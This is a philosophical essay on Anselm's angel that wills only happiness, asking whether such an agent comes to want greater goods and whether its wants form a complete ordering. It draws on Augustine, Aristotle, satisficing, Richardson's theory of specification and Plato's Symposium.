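# An agent that wants only happiness: whether it comes to want greater goods, and whether its wants form a single order

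## What does it mean to have happiness as the only fixed goal?

Suppose that a being wants only one thing for its own sake, which is to be happy, and wants everything else because of what it does for that happiness. If it learns of a greater happiness than the one it has been pursuing, does it now want the greater one, and more strongly than it wanted the old one? A related question is whether all the being's wants, however many it acquires, fall into a single order from worst to best. Both questions belong to moral psychology, the part of philosophy that deals with motives and choice. Much of the difficulty in answering them comes from the words "happiness", "greater" and "for the sake of", each of which has more than one meaning here.

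The thought experiment comes from Anselm of Canterbury (1033–1109), a Benedictine monk and later Archbishop of Canterbury, who is best known for arguing that God's existence follows from the idea of God. He wrote *On the Fall of the Devil* (*De casu diaboli*) at the abbey of Bec in Normandy between 1080 and 1086, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury*. It is a dialogue between a teacher and a student about how an angel could have sinned. In chapters 12 to 14, the teacher asks the student to imagine God making an angel in stages, and at one stage giving it a will for happiness and no other will. Anselm thought this angel would want the greater happiness.

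### Final goals, means and constituents

Ruth sings in a choir every Tuesday evening and takes a tram to get there. Suppose that, like the angel, she has her own happiness as her only final goal, the only thing she wants for its own sake and not for the sake of anything further. The tram ride is a means, which she wants because it brings about something else she wants. If the choir moved in next door, she would give up the tram and miss nothing. It seems more natural to say that singing with people she likes is a constituent of her happiness, part of what her being happy consists in, than to say that it brings about her happiness as the tram brings about her arrival. Without the choir she might still have a happy life, but it would be a different one from the happy life she has now.

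The phrase "for the sake of" covers both relations, and Anselm relies on it. In an exchange from chapter 13, which the blog essay *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) quotes at length, the teacher and student agree that a person who wills one thing for the sake of another really wills the other thing. The teacher concludes that someone who wills a thing for the sake of happiness wills nothing but happiness. Taken literally, this is too strong for means, since Ruth does want to catch the tram and is annoyed when she misses it. The sensible reading is that her want for the tram gets all its force from her want for happiness, and disappears if catching the tram no longer serves her happiness. Anselm's remark is closer to literally true of the singing, because to want a part of one's happiness is already to want happiness.

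Anselm's theology shows how hard it can be to distinguish a means to happiness from a part of it. Brower, in *Anselm on Ethics*, explains that for Anselm rational creatures exist in order to love God, and that this love is a precondition of happiness, which God gives as a reward. That makes the love look like a means. But Brower adds that happiness also partly consists in loving God, since to enjoy something is to possess what one loves.

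The distinction between a means to happiness and a part of it matters for an agent that learns. Ruth learns about a means to her goal when she hears of a faster tram, but she learns about the goal itself when she discovers that friendship is part of being happy. Working out the parts of a vague final goal, as opposed to finding means to it, is called specification.

A final goal is fixed because it is a standing inclination, not a passing wish. In *De concordia*, a later work, Anselm uses "will" to mean the faculty of willing, a settled disposition towards some end, or a particular act of willing, as Haratine explains in *How Anselm Separates Morality from Happiness*. A just person who is asleep still wills justice in the sense of having the disposition. Ruth likewise keeps her final goal while she is thinking about the shopping.

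A common medieval argument for having only one fixed goal, which Haratine reports, starts from chains of wants. Someone wants food for the sake of health and health for the sake of something further, and the chain must stop somewhere to avoid an endless regress. This is a reason to think that every chain has an end, but not that all chains have the same end. Ruth's chains might end in two different goals, her own happiness and her sister's. Scholars disagree about whether Anselm believed that real people pursue everything for the sake of their own happiness, but the thought experiment stipulates that the angel does.

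### What happiness might be

On the simplest account, happiness is pleasure, so Ruth is happy to the extent that she feels good and does not feel bad. Strictly speaking, the constituent of her happiness is then her enjoyment, and singing in the choir becomes a means to it, like the tram. Anything else that produced the same enjoyment would serve her equally well.

Other philosophers hold that happiness consists in getting what one wants. If the other singers could not stand Ruth but hid it perfectly, her evenings would feel just as they would among friends, so on the pleasure account she would lack nothing. But she wants friends and would not have them, so on the desire account she would be worse off, even if she never found out.

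This second account fits an agent like the angel badly. If happiness is getting what one wants, and the agent wants only happiness for its own sake, then at bottom it wants its wants satisfied, and there is no further want for that one to be about. Basic desires that do not derive from the desire for happiness would remove the circularity, but then happiness would no longer be the agent's only final goal. Appealing to what the agent would want if it were fully informed does not solve the problem, because one must still say what an informed agent with this one goal would want. Satisfied desire may be a good account of happiness for ordinary people, who want many things for their own sake.

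The third account identifies happiness with a fully developed life. In its medieval form, as Brower and Haratine both describe it, each kind of thing has its own capacities, and the good of a thing lies in exercising them fully. Haratine's stock example is a knife, which is a better knife the better it cuts. Human beings have reason and will, so they live well when they use these well. On this account, Ruth's singing counts toward her happiness because it develops something in her, and she could be wrong about how well her life is going.

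Anselm calls whatever benefits an agent *commodum*, "advantage", and he holds that happiness consists of advantages. Sadler, another reader of Anselm's ethics, describes the will for happiness as directed at a range of useful or beneficial goods. Brower understands advantage as the value a thing has when it fully actualises its capacities, and happiness as Anselm's name for that condition in a rational creature. This places Anselm with the third account, and most of the evidence supports it.

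Two details fit this classification less neatly. Sandra Visser and Thomas Williams, in their chapter of Davies and Leftow's *Cambridge Companion to Anselm* (2004), point out that an angel unable to have the best things would will lesser ones, down to "the base and impure things that please irrational animals", so even low pleasures count as advantages. They also quote Anselm's remark that a good angel, after its reward, no longer sees what more it could will, which sounds like satisfied desire. Neither detail need change the classification, because a developed life can include pleasures, and having nothing left to want may be a sign of complete happiness rather than what happiness is.

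In chapter 12, in Haratine's translation, Anselm sets aside the happiness that goes with justice and speaks of the happiness that everyone wills, "even the unjust". The angel thus wants natural well-being in a broad sense. This idea includes no unit for adding up advantages, so a "greater" happiness might contain more advantages or better ones.

### A goal fixed by description and a goal fixed by measure

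People can share the goal of happiness and disagree about what it is. Augustine of Hippo (354–430), a major influence on Anselm according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury*, discusses this in *De Trinitate*. He finds it remarkable that everyone has the same will to be blessed, yet some people think blessedness lies in goodness of mind and others in bodily pleasure. He explains that they disagree because not all of them know what the blessedness they want is.

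On Augustine's picture, people have a goal fixed by description, because they aim at whatever happiness turns out to be. An agent with a goal fixed by measure aims to maximise one particular quantity that it now takes happiness to be. For example, one version of Ruth might want to be happy, whatever that involves. Another might rate how pleasant each evening was from 0 to 10, with the highest possible total as her final goal.

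Suppose both of them learn about teaching children to sing. The work is tiring, and the evenings would average 6 where choir evenings average 7, but the life as a whole would be richer and truly happier. The first Ruth has a reason to change her plans, but the second has a reason to stay with the choir, since 1,000 evenings of teaching would lower her total by 1,000 points. She need not be stupid or badly informed. She may even agree that happiness really consists in teaching, and reply that she never wanted happiness in that sense. If a harmless pill would add a point to every evening, the second Ruth must want it, while the first would have to ask whether what it gives her is happiness.

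Both versions of the agent keep their final goal, and both can learn. The second can discover any number of new means to happiness, but no new constituents of it, because the scoring rule already fixes what counts.

For an agent whose goal is fixed by measure, a greater happiness is a larger amount of the quantity it already seeks, and it is hard to see how the agent could fail to want that. For an agent whose goal is fixed by description, a greater happiness is one that is greater by the true standard, which the agent may understand only in part. Whether this agent will want the greater happiness is open to argument, because it has to recognise the new good as part of happiness and then be moved by that recognition.

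The two kinds of goal can be difficult to tell apart from outside. An agent that aims at whatever happiness turns out to be must still act on its present best guess, so on an ordinary day both Ruths make the same choices. If happiness is pleasure, and the scores track pleasure accurately, they will always choose alike. They will choose differently only when the guess proves wrong. The distinction also assumes that an agent can be wrong about what happiness is. If happiness were only what an agent currently takes it to be, then aiming at whatever happiness turns out to be would mean aiming at the agent's present measure, and the first kind of goal would be the same as the second.

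Anselm did not draw this distinction, but his angel seems to have a goal fixed by description. Haratine describes the will for happiness as a disposition towards goods that increase the agent's happiness, "whether perceived or actual", which allows the agent to be mistaken about its own goal. Such mistakes were a standard case in the wider tradition. Haratine gives the example of a person who eats several pints of ice cream at one sitting because she believes it will make her happier. She is wrong, but she is still acting for the sake of happiness.

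### Three claims about what the agent wants

To ask whether the agent's wants form a single order, we first need to define an ordering. An ordering ranks options as better, worse or equal using the relation "at least as good as". Its main condition is that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A is better than B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and the two are equal when each is at least as good as the other. An ordering is complete if, in every pair of options, one option is at least as good as the other, and incomplete if there is any pair in which neither is.

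Such an unranked pair differs from a pair of equals. Suppose a year in the choir and a year of teaching are exactly equal for Ruth, and a choir year with a concert tour is better than a plain choir year. Then the tour year must also be better than the year of teaching. It is at least as good as teaching, because it is at least as good as the plain choir year, which is at least as good as teaching. And if teaching were at least as good as the tour year, the plain choir year would be too, which contradicts the supposition that the tour year is better. When the choir and teaching are unranked, this argument does not apply, and the tour year and the year of teaching may be unranked too.

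A goal fixed by a measure gives a complete ordering if every option has a score, because for any two scores, one is at least as large as the other. A goal fixed by description doesn't guarantee such an ordering. Whether choir and teaching can be ranked against each other depends on what happiness turns out to be, and it might turn out to have parts that can't be measured on a common scale.

Three claims about an agent with this one goal are easy to confuse. The weakest is that it can come to want greater goods than those it began with. This requires only that it can learn of them and that its inclination to be happy extends to goods it had not heard of. The second, much stronger claim is that whenever the agent understands that one good would make it happier than another, it must want the first more. Anselm held something close to this, since in Visser and Williams's paraphrase the angel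 wills happiness more intensely the more highly it rates that happiness. The third claim is that all the agent's wants form a single complete ordering.

The "must" in the second claim applies to the end for which the agent acts. Her choice of objects remains open until she has judged which of them serves that end, so she need not pursue every good she sees. Haratine imagines a person with only the will for happiness who is offered a bagel just after finishing a meal. She can refuse it if she thinks she will be happier without it, much as a horse can see good grass and leave it alone.

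The second and third claims need separate arguments, because neither implies the other. Ruth might want the greater happiness whenever she recognises it and still face pairs of lives where neither offers greater happiness and the two are not equal. She might also rank every option, with teaching at the top, and feel no desire to teach, just as someone can know that a walk would do her good and still stay on the sofa.

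## Why did Anselm think that an angel wanting only happiness would want ever greater goods?

Anselm reasoned that if the angel understood that a greater happiness was possible and did not want it more, then either it would not want happiness wholeheartedly or it would want something else as well. His thought experiment in chapters 12 and 13 of *On the Fall of the Devil* rules out both. He then traces the angel's single want upwards to likeness with God and downwards to the pleasures of animals.

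### Where the first want comes from

In chapter 12 the teacher supposes that God has given the angel the power of willing but that the angel does not yet will anything. Haratine reads Anselm as giving a regress argument that such an angel cannot move itself to will. To bring about its first act of will, the angel would have to will to do so. But that would already be an act of will, and it would need another one before it, and so on without end. God therefore has to supply the first inclination.

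Anselm could accept that people often want things without having willed to want them. Ruth wakes up wanting breakfast without first deciding to want it, because she is by nature a creature that needs food. His point is that an angel's first want must also come from its nature. In *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, Barnwell states the underlying principle that there is no unmotivated willing.

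Anselm has two reasons for making happiness the first thing the angel wants. The first is that nobody can be happy without willing to be happy. The second is that neither fear nor attraction can move a being that does not already want to avoid harm and gain advantages. In Haratine's translation, he ascribes this natural will to every creature that is aware of advantage, not just to rational ones. So the angel at this stage has the most basic motive a creature can have, and an intellect able to think about where that motive leads.

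### Does the angel will nothing but happiness?

At the start of Chapter 13, the student cannot work out whether an angel that wants only happiness can will anything else. If it cannot, then it cannot will the things it believes lead to happiness, and it is odd to say that someone wills happiness but none of the steps towards it. If it can will those things, then it seems able to will something other than happiness. The teacher answers that whoever wills a means really wills its end.

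Taken literally, this conflicts with what Anselm said about means in an earlier dialogue, translated as *Anselm of Canterbury on Free Will*. There he distinguishes willing health for its own sake from willing to drink absinthe for the sake of health, and applies the distinction to a man who lies to save his life. The man would rather tell the truth, so in one sense he lies unwillingly. But the teacher insists that he does will the lie. If people never really willed their means, the liar could say he had willed only to stay alive, and Anselm could not hold him responsible for abandoning the truth.

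The weaker claim, that happiness is the only thing the angel wills for its own sake, is enough for the rest of the chapter. Suppose Ruth hesitates over a better life because she would have to give up the choir. If she wants only happiness for its own sake, the choir matters to her only for the happiness it gives her, so she will still want the other life if it is better even after subtracting that loss.

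The blog essay *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* argues that Anselm is entitled to say only that the angel can will what it *believes* leads to happiness. If an angel wrongly believed that ruling the other angels would make it happy, it would in fact be pursuing a miserable life.

In Anselm's account of the real fall, Barnwell explains, the angels who sinned did not know that God would punish them, and they had reasons to expect that he would not. There was no precedent for punishment, they assumed that God would not let one of his creatures be condemned, and God had already settled how many would live in his fellowship for ever. Had they known what would follow, their desire for happiness would have been enough to hold them back. The will for happiness depends on what the angel believes, so a mistaken angel pursues the wrong thing as eagerly as it would the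 right one. Anselm's claim about greater happiness needs the same qualification. The angel wants more strongly whatever it believes to be the greater happiness, and where it ranks goods wrongly, its wants will be in the wrong order too.

The angel also cannot stop wanting happiness, because it received this inclination with its nature and has no other inclination that could oppose it. Haratine compares the angel, on Anselm's view, to grazing horses and the revolving heavens, which also act from natures that God gave them.

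### The argument for wanting the greater happiness more

With these pieces in place, the growth step can go into numbered form:

1. The angel wants happiness wholeheartedly, because the inclination belongs to its nature and it cannot resist it.
2. The angel wants nothing else for its own sake.
3. The angel understands that one happiness is greater than another.
4. If the angel did not want the greater happiness more, then either it would want happiness only half-heartedly, or it would want something else that kept it from wanting the greater happiness more.
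5. Premise 1 excludes half-hearted wanting, and premise 2 excludes the rival want.
6. So the angel wants the greater happiness more.

The argument is valid, and premises 1 and 2 are true by stipulation, so whether it succeeds depends mainly on premise 4. That premise needs a reason to think those two explanations are the only ones.

Anselm's view of how wants lose their force is part of the answer. In chapter 3 the student tells the teacher that he has often begun something with the will and the power to finish it, and then not finished because his will changed. Goebel, in *Anselm von Canterbury über Willensstärke und Willensschwäche*, points out that Anselm uses an unusual Latin verb for what is missing in such cases, *pervelle*, to will a thing through to the end. Anselm's example is a miser who wants to keep his coin but wants bread more, and cannot have the bread without parting with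 the coin. His want for the coin gives way because a stronger want displaces it. If wants gave way only to stronger ones, an angel whose single final goal was happiness would never fall short of wanting the greater happiness, because it would have no other final goal to compete with it. But a want can also stop growing because it has been met, and the miser's case does not cover that.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Wanting the greater happiness more could mean preferring it to a lesser one, or it could mean that the angel's desire to be happy grows stronger. Anselm seems to mean the second, since he says that the higher the angel understands happiness can be, the more it wills happiness, but his argument supports only the first. Ruth would rather win £200 than £100, but she need not care more about money when she hears that the prize has doubled.

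If an agent with only one final goal came to want it more intensely, the change would be hard to detect, because the agent has no other final goal that the stronger desire could override. The change might show in the agent's attitude to risk, if the agent became more willing to give up a secure happiness for a chance of a greater one, but Anselm does not discuss this. Wood (2016), in *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, finds Anselm's framework too imprecise for analysing the relative strength of the devil's desires, and uses the economists' theory of consumer preference instead. It seems safest to read Anselm's claim that the angel would want ever greater goods as a claim about preference rather than about intensity of desire.

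### Can the angel compare forms of happiness?

Premise 3 requires that the angel can see one happiness as greater than another. Anselm's general view of value encouraged this assumption. In the *Monologion*, written a few years earlier, he treats it as obvious that a horse is better by nature than a piece of wood, and a human being better than a horse. Brower describes the standard medieval view, much of which Anselm shares. In that view, degrees of development are quantitative and can be compared even across kinds. A human being has "more being" than a plant because it has all of a plant's capacities, such as growth and reproduction, as well as reason and will.

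That gives a clear answer when one life contains everything another contains and something more, but no answer when each life has something the other lacks. For example, one version of Ruth might become a fine singer and neglect her friends, while another keeps her friends and never learns to sing in tune. Brower remarks that most actual things are good of their kind in some respects and not in others, so there can be many such pairs. The growth step still holds, because it concerns only cases in which the angel sees that one happiness is greater. But it covers fewer cases than the phrase "the higher it understands happiness can be" suggests, because that phrase implies that happiness, like height, has only one dimension.

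### Likeness to God

The greatest happiness the angel knows of is God's, so Anselm concludes that the angel would will to be like God. The student accepts this too quickly. The conclusion also requires that the angel see this happiness as one that could be its own and think it attainable, and the growth step establishes neither.

The angel wants its own happiness, not happiness in general. If Ruth learns that her sister has a happier life, she gains something new to want only if she could have a life like her sister's. On the developed-life account, which fits most of what Anselm says, the greatest happiness for an angel is that of a fully developed angel. God's happiness is greater, but it belongs to a different kind of being, and lacking it does not make an angel deficient as an angel. Anselm's conclusion follows only if an angel is capable of being like God in happiness, or if the angel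 wants the best happiness there is rather than the best for its kind.

Anselm later gave a reason for doubt. In *De concordia* he describes happiness as a sufficiency of suitable advantages without any need. He says Adam had it in paradise even though the angels' happiness was greater, because having less than someone else is not the same as being in need. So a creature can be happy, and lack nothing it ought to have, even if a greater happiness exists. The natural defence of chapter 13 is that Adam also had justice, which could limit his wants. The angel has only the will for happiness, so suitability could limit its wants only if "suitable" meant something to it besides "advantageous".

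No creature can become God's equal, and in chapter 4 the student asks how the devil could have willed to be like God when nobody can even conceive of another such being. The teacher replies that the devil need not have aimed at complete equality. By willing something against God's will, he acted as if his own will had no superior, which is true only of God's will. This explains how the devil could have willed to be like God in independence. But the angel of chapter 13 wants to be like God in happiness, and the teacher's reply doesn't resolve the student's difficulty in that case.

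Goebel's work on Anselm's vocabulary offers a better answer. Someone who wills a thing in the strict sense acts on it as soon as the chance comes, and so needs the power to do it. Wishing requires no such power, so people can wish for the impossible. Goebel says Anselm drew this distinction more clearly than any other thinker of the Latin Middle Ages, though he did so by distinguishing several senses of "will", not by using a separate word. If the angel knows it cannot be as happy as God, it can still wish to be, while it pursues the greatest happiness it thinks it can have. If it wrongly believes it can equal God, it will try to.

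In the main story, the devil wanted something attainable. Wood notes that the good he disobeyed to get was a real benefit, and that God later gave it to the angels who had obeyed. God wanted the devil to have it too, but not yet. Anselm does not say what this good was.

The greatest happiness may be beyond the one-willed angel for a different reason. Barnwell observes that, for Anselm, only those who are happy through being just are truly happy. An angel that can will nothing except happiness cannot be just, so it cannot have the true happiness it wants. A short work of uncertain authorship that uses Anselm's terms, available in Spanish as *libro sobre la voluntad*, concludes that the inclination to benefit, on its own, only makes its owner miserable because it never attains what it desires. If that is right, learning about greater goods does not help the angel, since each one it discovers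 is another thing it wants and does not have.

### Why not stop at enough?

In the argument so far, the angel wants as much happiness as possible. Barnwell says explicitly that it "would will as much happiness as it could". Haratine says in a note that he assumes rational agents do not choose lesser goods when other things are equal, but that his reading of the angel does not require this. The step to wanting ever greater goods does require something like this assumption.

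In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that real people do not choose by looking for the best option. Someone selling a house can't hear every offer that might ever come before she accepts one, so she decides on a price that would satisfy her and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. An angel that satisficed would settle for a happiness that was good enough, and would not want a better one even if it learned of it. It would still want happiness wholeheartedly and have no other goal. Premise 4 leaves out this possibility.

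Simon's own version poses little problem for Anselm's view. The seller stops looking because searching takes time and she cannot foresee all the offers. If she had two offers at once that differed only in price, she would take the higher. Simon also holds that people raise their standards when good options prove easy to find. An angel of this type would therefore raise its standard on learning that a greater happiness was within easy reach, and would want roughly what Anselm says it would.

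In the 1980s, the moral philosopher Michael Slote defended the bolder view that it can be reasonable to turn down a better option even when taking it requires no extra sacrifice. In one of his examples, a person who feels perfectly content in the middle of the afternoon declines a snack she would enjoy. She declines because she is fine as she is, not because she is on a diet or saving her appetite for dinner.

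The best reply on Anselm's behalf is to ask why she declines the snack. If she values moderation for its own sake, she has a second final goal, which the angel lacks. If she is happier being moderate, the snack was not the greater happiness. If she has no reason for preferring to go without, her choice looks like the unmotivated willing that Anselm ruled out in chapter 12.

This reply works against an agent that *prefers* the lesser good, but not against an angel whose only final goal is to be happy enough. Such an angel is indifferent between two lives that are both happy enough, so it can take the lesser one without a reason for favouring it, as a shopper takes the nearer of two identical tins. Premise 4 is false of this angel, because it pursues its single goal wholeheartedly and yet does not want the greater happiness more.

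In textbook consumer theory, people's preferences must form an ordering. A further assumption, called non-satiation, is that people always prefer more to less. Anselm needs a similar assumption, and he has some grounds for it. He says that the rewarded angels no longer see what more they could will, which suggests that an angel keeps wanting more as long as it can see something greater. But those angels had everything they could want, so their case does not show what an angel would do if it had enough but could still see something greater.

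Maximising also runs into a problem when there is no maximum. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that improves for ever, so that an immortal who insists on drinking it at its best never opens the bottle. God's happiness sets an upper limit on what the angel wants. But if the angel can't reach that limit but can reach every level below it by waiting long enough, then there is no greatest attainable happiness, and the angel will have to settle for less than it could have had.

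On balance, an angel that wants only happiness would come to want ever greater goods if its inclination to advantage has no built-in stopping point, which is probably what Anselm meant by a will for happiness. An angel could coherently be content with enough, but it would have a different kind of will. The answer also depends on what happiness is, because Anselm's angel seems to aim at whatever happiness turns out to be. If happiness is a sufficiency, as *De concordia* has it, such an angel would have a stopping point, even if it did not know of one when it started.

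### Greatest first, lesser goods as a fallback

Anselm also considers what the angel wills when the greater and truer advantages are out of reach. It wills whatever lesser ones it can have, and if nothing else is left, it wills the low pleasures that animals enjoy. The same inclination that led it to want likeness to God now leads it to want these pleasures, because they are the best advantages remaining.

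Suppose angels could eat, and an angel can have only one of three goods. It ranks a happiness like God's first, the knowledge proper to an angel second, and a full stomach third. It takes the happiness like God's if it believes it can. If that is impossible, it takes the knowledge, and it takes the full stomach only if the knowledge is impossible too. Its choice depends on what is available, but its ranking does not change. An angel left with the full stomach may still wish for the knowledge. Its acceptance of the lower good looks much like what Anselm calls "conceding", which Goebel describes as willing one thing despite a contrary wish.

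The angel treats lesser goods as a fallback only when it cannot have them together with greater ones. If it could have both knowledge and a full stomach without giving up any of either, it would want both, since each adds to its happiness. Anselm does not say whether many small advantages could add up to more than one large one. Nor does he say that the angel can rank every advantage against every other. His text supports a rule by which the angel pursues the greatest good it believes it can attain, and turns to lesser goods when it believes the greater ones are out of reach.

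Moral worth plays no part in this ranking. Anselm's student says the angel is neither just in wanting to be like God, since that is not fitting for a creature, nor unjust, since it cannot help wanting this. He says the same of wanting the lowest pleasures. Whether the angel wants the highest advantages or the lowest, its will is "the work and gift of God", and in Anselm's view it is no more open to praise or blame than a horse's appetite for grass. The angel gains a reason to want less than it could have only in chapter 14, when God adds a will for justice.

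## How can wants change while the final goal stays the same?

Anselm's angel turns to lesser goods when it believes the greater ones are out of reach, but other beliefs can redirect an agent's wants too. Ruth might find a better means to her goal, such as the faster tram, or discover that teaching, which she had always thought a chore, is part of her happiness. She might also have an experience or learn a concept that she needed in order to appreciate some good at all. Before she first sang in harmony, other people could tell her they loved it, but she could not have known what they loved.

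An agent can clearly change its means without changing its goal, as when someone swaps a cloak for a coat (an example adapted from Wiggins's *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, 1980). When an agent learns something about the goal itself, it is less obvious that the goal has stayed the same.

### Changing one's mind about what happiness is

Suppose an agent wants happiness, whatever that is, but is unsure whether happiness is pleasure or understanding. The agent gives probability p to pleasure and 1 − p to understanding. It can have either a comfortable life or a scholar's life, and it scores each by how happy that life would make it under each hypothesis.

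| | If happiness is pleasure | If happiness is understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable life | 10 | 2 |
| Scholar's life | 4 | 9 |

The agent compares the two lives by weighting each score by the probability of its hypothesis. The comfortable life has an expected score of 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p, and the scholar's life has 4p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 5p. So the comfortable life has the higher expected score when p is above 7/13, or about 0.54.

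At first p is 0.8. The comfortable life scores 8.4 and the scholar's life 5.0, so the agent wants the comfortable one. Then it thinks about cases like Ruth and the singers who secretly could not stand her, and finds that it can't call her happy among them. After more such reflection, p falls to 0.2. Now the comfortable life scores 3.6 and the scholar's life 8.0. The ranking has reversed, although the goal and the four scores in the table have not changed. An agent whose goal was fixed by measure, with pleasure as the measure, would still choose the comfortable life, by 10 to 4.

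The calculation assumes that the agent chooses by expected score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a more cautious rule, maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. An agent using maximin would choose the scholar's life at both values of p, because that life's worst score is 4 and the comfortable life's is 2. It would switch to the comfortable life only if it became certain that happiness was pleasure.

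A more doubtful assumption is that a point means the same under both hypotheses. The comfortable life is 6 points ahead if happiness is pleasure and 7 points behind if happiness is understanding, and the calculation weighs these gaps directly against each other. If a point of understanding is instead worth k points of pleasure, the comfortable life is the better choice when 6p is greater than 7k(1 − p), where p is the probability that happiness is pleasure. The reversal disappears if k is 4, because p then has to be above about 0.82 and the agent should prefer the scholar's life even at the start. It also disappears if k is 0.2, because p has to be above only about 0.19 and the agent should stay with the comfortable life to the end.

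Both columns are supposed to measure how happy the agent would be, but happiness is something different under each hypothesis, so neither hypothesis can supply a neutral unit. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew faces a similar problem in combining the values of a person's earlier and later selves, and proposes scaling them to each other by matching intervals. Whether any such method works is an open question.

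The main point of the example holds without an agreed value of k. As long as k is positive, the comfortable life ranks higher when p is close enough to 1, and the scholar's life ranks higher when p is close enough to 0. So a change of belief can always reverse the ranking, and k determines only how large the change must be. If k has no correct value, though, the agent will have no definite ranking of the two lives for a range of probabilities.

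### Working out what a vague goal involves

The agent in the example had two finished hypotheses to choose between. People who want to be happy are usually in a worse position, more like the French transport planners Millgram (2008) describes in *Specificationism*. In the 1970s and 1980s, government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a system in which a passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without changes or stops. A commuter might say that someone should build it. Millgram replies "build what?", because until someone has finished deciding what the system is, no supplier can bid for a part and the goal is not definite enough for anyone to find means to it.

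Aristotle seems to leave no room for reasoning of this kind when he says, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, he says, does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. But *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends* (Cammack, 2013) explains that the Greek phrase translated as "means" is broader than the English word. It literally covers things "toward" ends, or things that contribute to them.

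Several philosophers have used this breadth. The title of Aurel Kolnai's 1961–62 paper, *Deliberation is of Ends*, contradicts the usual translation of Aristotle. Clarke, in a review of *Varieties of Practical Reasoning*, counts Kolnai and Wiggins among those who object that the means-end model treats the end as fixed. Wiggins argues that the things that contribute to an end include its constituents as well as the means to it. On his reading, Aristotle treats finding and specifying the end as partly an intellectual problem, and holds that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than the other way around.

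Cammack thinks this gets Aristotle wrong. If deciding what counts as the end were one of the things that contribute to the end, there would be no distinction between the two, and Aristotle draws one. Aristotle also never uses his verb for deliberating to describe inquiry into happiness, preferring verbs that mean searching, defining or examining. In Cammack's view, Aristotle confines deliberation to what is in our power, and our ends are not in our power because they come from nature. Cammack allows that people can reason about ends in other ways, quite possibly including specification, so part of this dispute is only about whether to call such reasoning deliberation. The point about nature matters more here, because Anselm's angel also receives its goal with its nature. When the angel works out what happiness consists in, it therefore seems to be discovering the answer rather than deciding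 it.

The fullest theory of specification comes from the philosopher Henry Richardson. *Specifying ends* (Richardson 1994) defines specification as a relation between two ends or norms, and distinguishes it from both deducing conclusions from a rule and finding means. Jagannathan retells one of his examples. Charlene, a college student, has always wanted to be surgeon-general, but discovers that she could get into medical school only by cheating in organic chemistry. She is unwilling to cheat, and realises that she does not want to join a profession to win the respect of people who would have no qualms about cheating. She chooses law instead, which suits her better anyway because she does well in history and philosophy. Both plans are attempts at a fulfilling career, but she has changed her idea of what such a career would be.

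Charlene could have revised it in other ways, so Richardson needs a standard for telling good specifications from arbitrary ones, and he chooses coherence. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, says that one should specify an end so that it fits best with all one's other ends. His later chapter *Practical coherence* (1994) rejects the view that one or a few first principles support everything else. Any firm starting points are likely to be specific and scattered, and people build up support for their aims by connecting those aims with one another. Charlene is surer that she won't cheat than she is of any theory about careers, so it makes sense for her to change the theory. Richardson's *Moral Reasoning* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a way to "prune and adjust" one's commitments without first finding a common measure of their strength. If this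 works, it avoids the problem of finding the right k.

An agent with one final goal cannot use the standard quite as Charlene does. She cares about honesty independently, so it can shape her idea of a career, but Anselm's angel has no independent concerns. The angel can still look for coherence among its judgements about happiness by adjusting its general account of happiness to fit its verdicts on particular lives, and vice versa.

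Jagannathan describes a related danger. Suppose that Charlene's interest in environmental activism led her to want a fulfilling career that did not take up too much time. This goal is more specific than the original, but the limit on her hours does not seem to serve the goal of a fulfilling career. She added it for the sake of something else. If an agent that supposedly wanted only happiness specified its goal in this way, it would now have a second final goal.

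The best-known worry about coherence is that several specifications may be equally coherent. Ruth could organise her life around performing, practise alone, travel, befriend other soloists and think of happiness as excellence. She could also organise it around teaching, stay in one town, see her old friends and think of happiness as being useful to people she knows. In each life, her aims and judgements would support one another. Two copies of Ruth might therefore start from the same vague wish, reason without a mistake and end up wanting different things.

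Richardson does not think that a higher principle has to break such ties. Garver's review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* quotes him as writing that it is "the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". This is a reasonable answer if Ruth partly decides what her happiness consists in. If she doesn't, declaring the matter closed does not make her right, and her judgements could fit together and all be wrong.

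*Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt University dissertation, points to a further problem. The most coherent set of aims may change radically when circumstances change a little. If a cancelled concert leads Ruth to switch from performing to teaching, and a rude pupil leads her to switch back, she doesn't seem to have learned anything about happiness either time. So coherence seems more like a way to check a specification than what makes it correct.

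### Seeing a good for the first time

Ruth can imagine both of those lives, but the lover in Plato's *Symposium* cannot imagine where his love will take him. Socrates reports a conversation with Diotima, a priestess, who asks him what a person gains by getting good things. He answers that the person will be happy, and they agree there is no need to ask why anyone wants happiness. She then describes an ascent (210a to 212a). The lover begins with one beautiful body and notices that other bodies have a similar beauty. He comes to value beautiful souls more than bodies, then sees the beauty of practices and laws, and then of the sciences. At the top he sees beauty itself, which never fades and is beautiful in every respect.

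He needs a guide, because someone who cares only about faces doesn't know what it would be like to find a law beautiful. Each stage enables him to appreciate the next and helps him understand the one before, since he now knows what drew him to the first body. This makes the ascent look like a growing understanding of one goal.

The first person he loved may see it differently. In Benjamin Jowett's translation, used in the Plato anthology *A Nature of Wondrous Beauty*, the lover uses the lower beauties "as steps only". *The Virtues of Platonic Love*, a partial defence of Plato, discusses the common complaint that this leaves loved individuals with no value except as rungs on a ladder. Whether the lover has kept his goal depends on what he wanted for its own sake. If he wanted happiness and thought it lay with this one person, he now understands his goal better. If he wanted this person's love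 for its own sake, he has replaced that goal with another. And if loving particular people is part of happiness, as it seems to be for Ruth, then understanding happiness better would not lead anyone to leave them behind.

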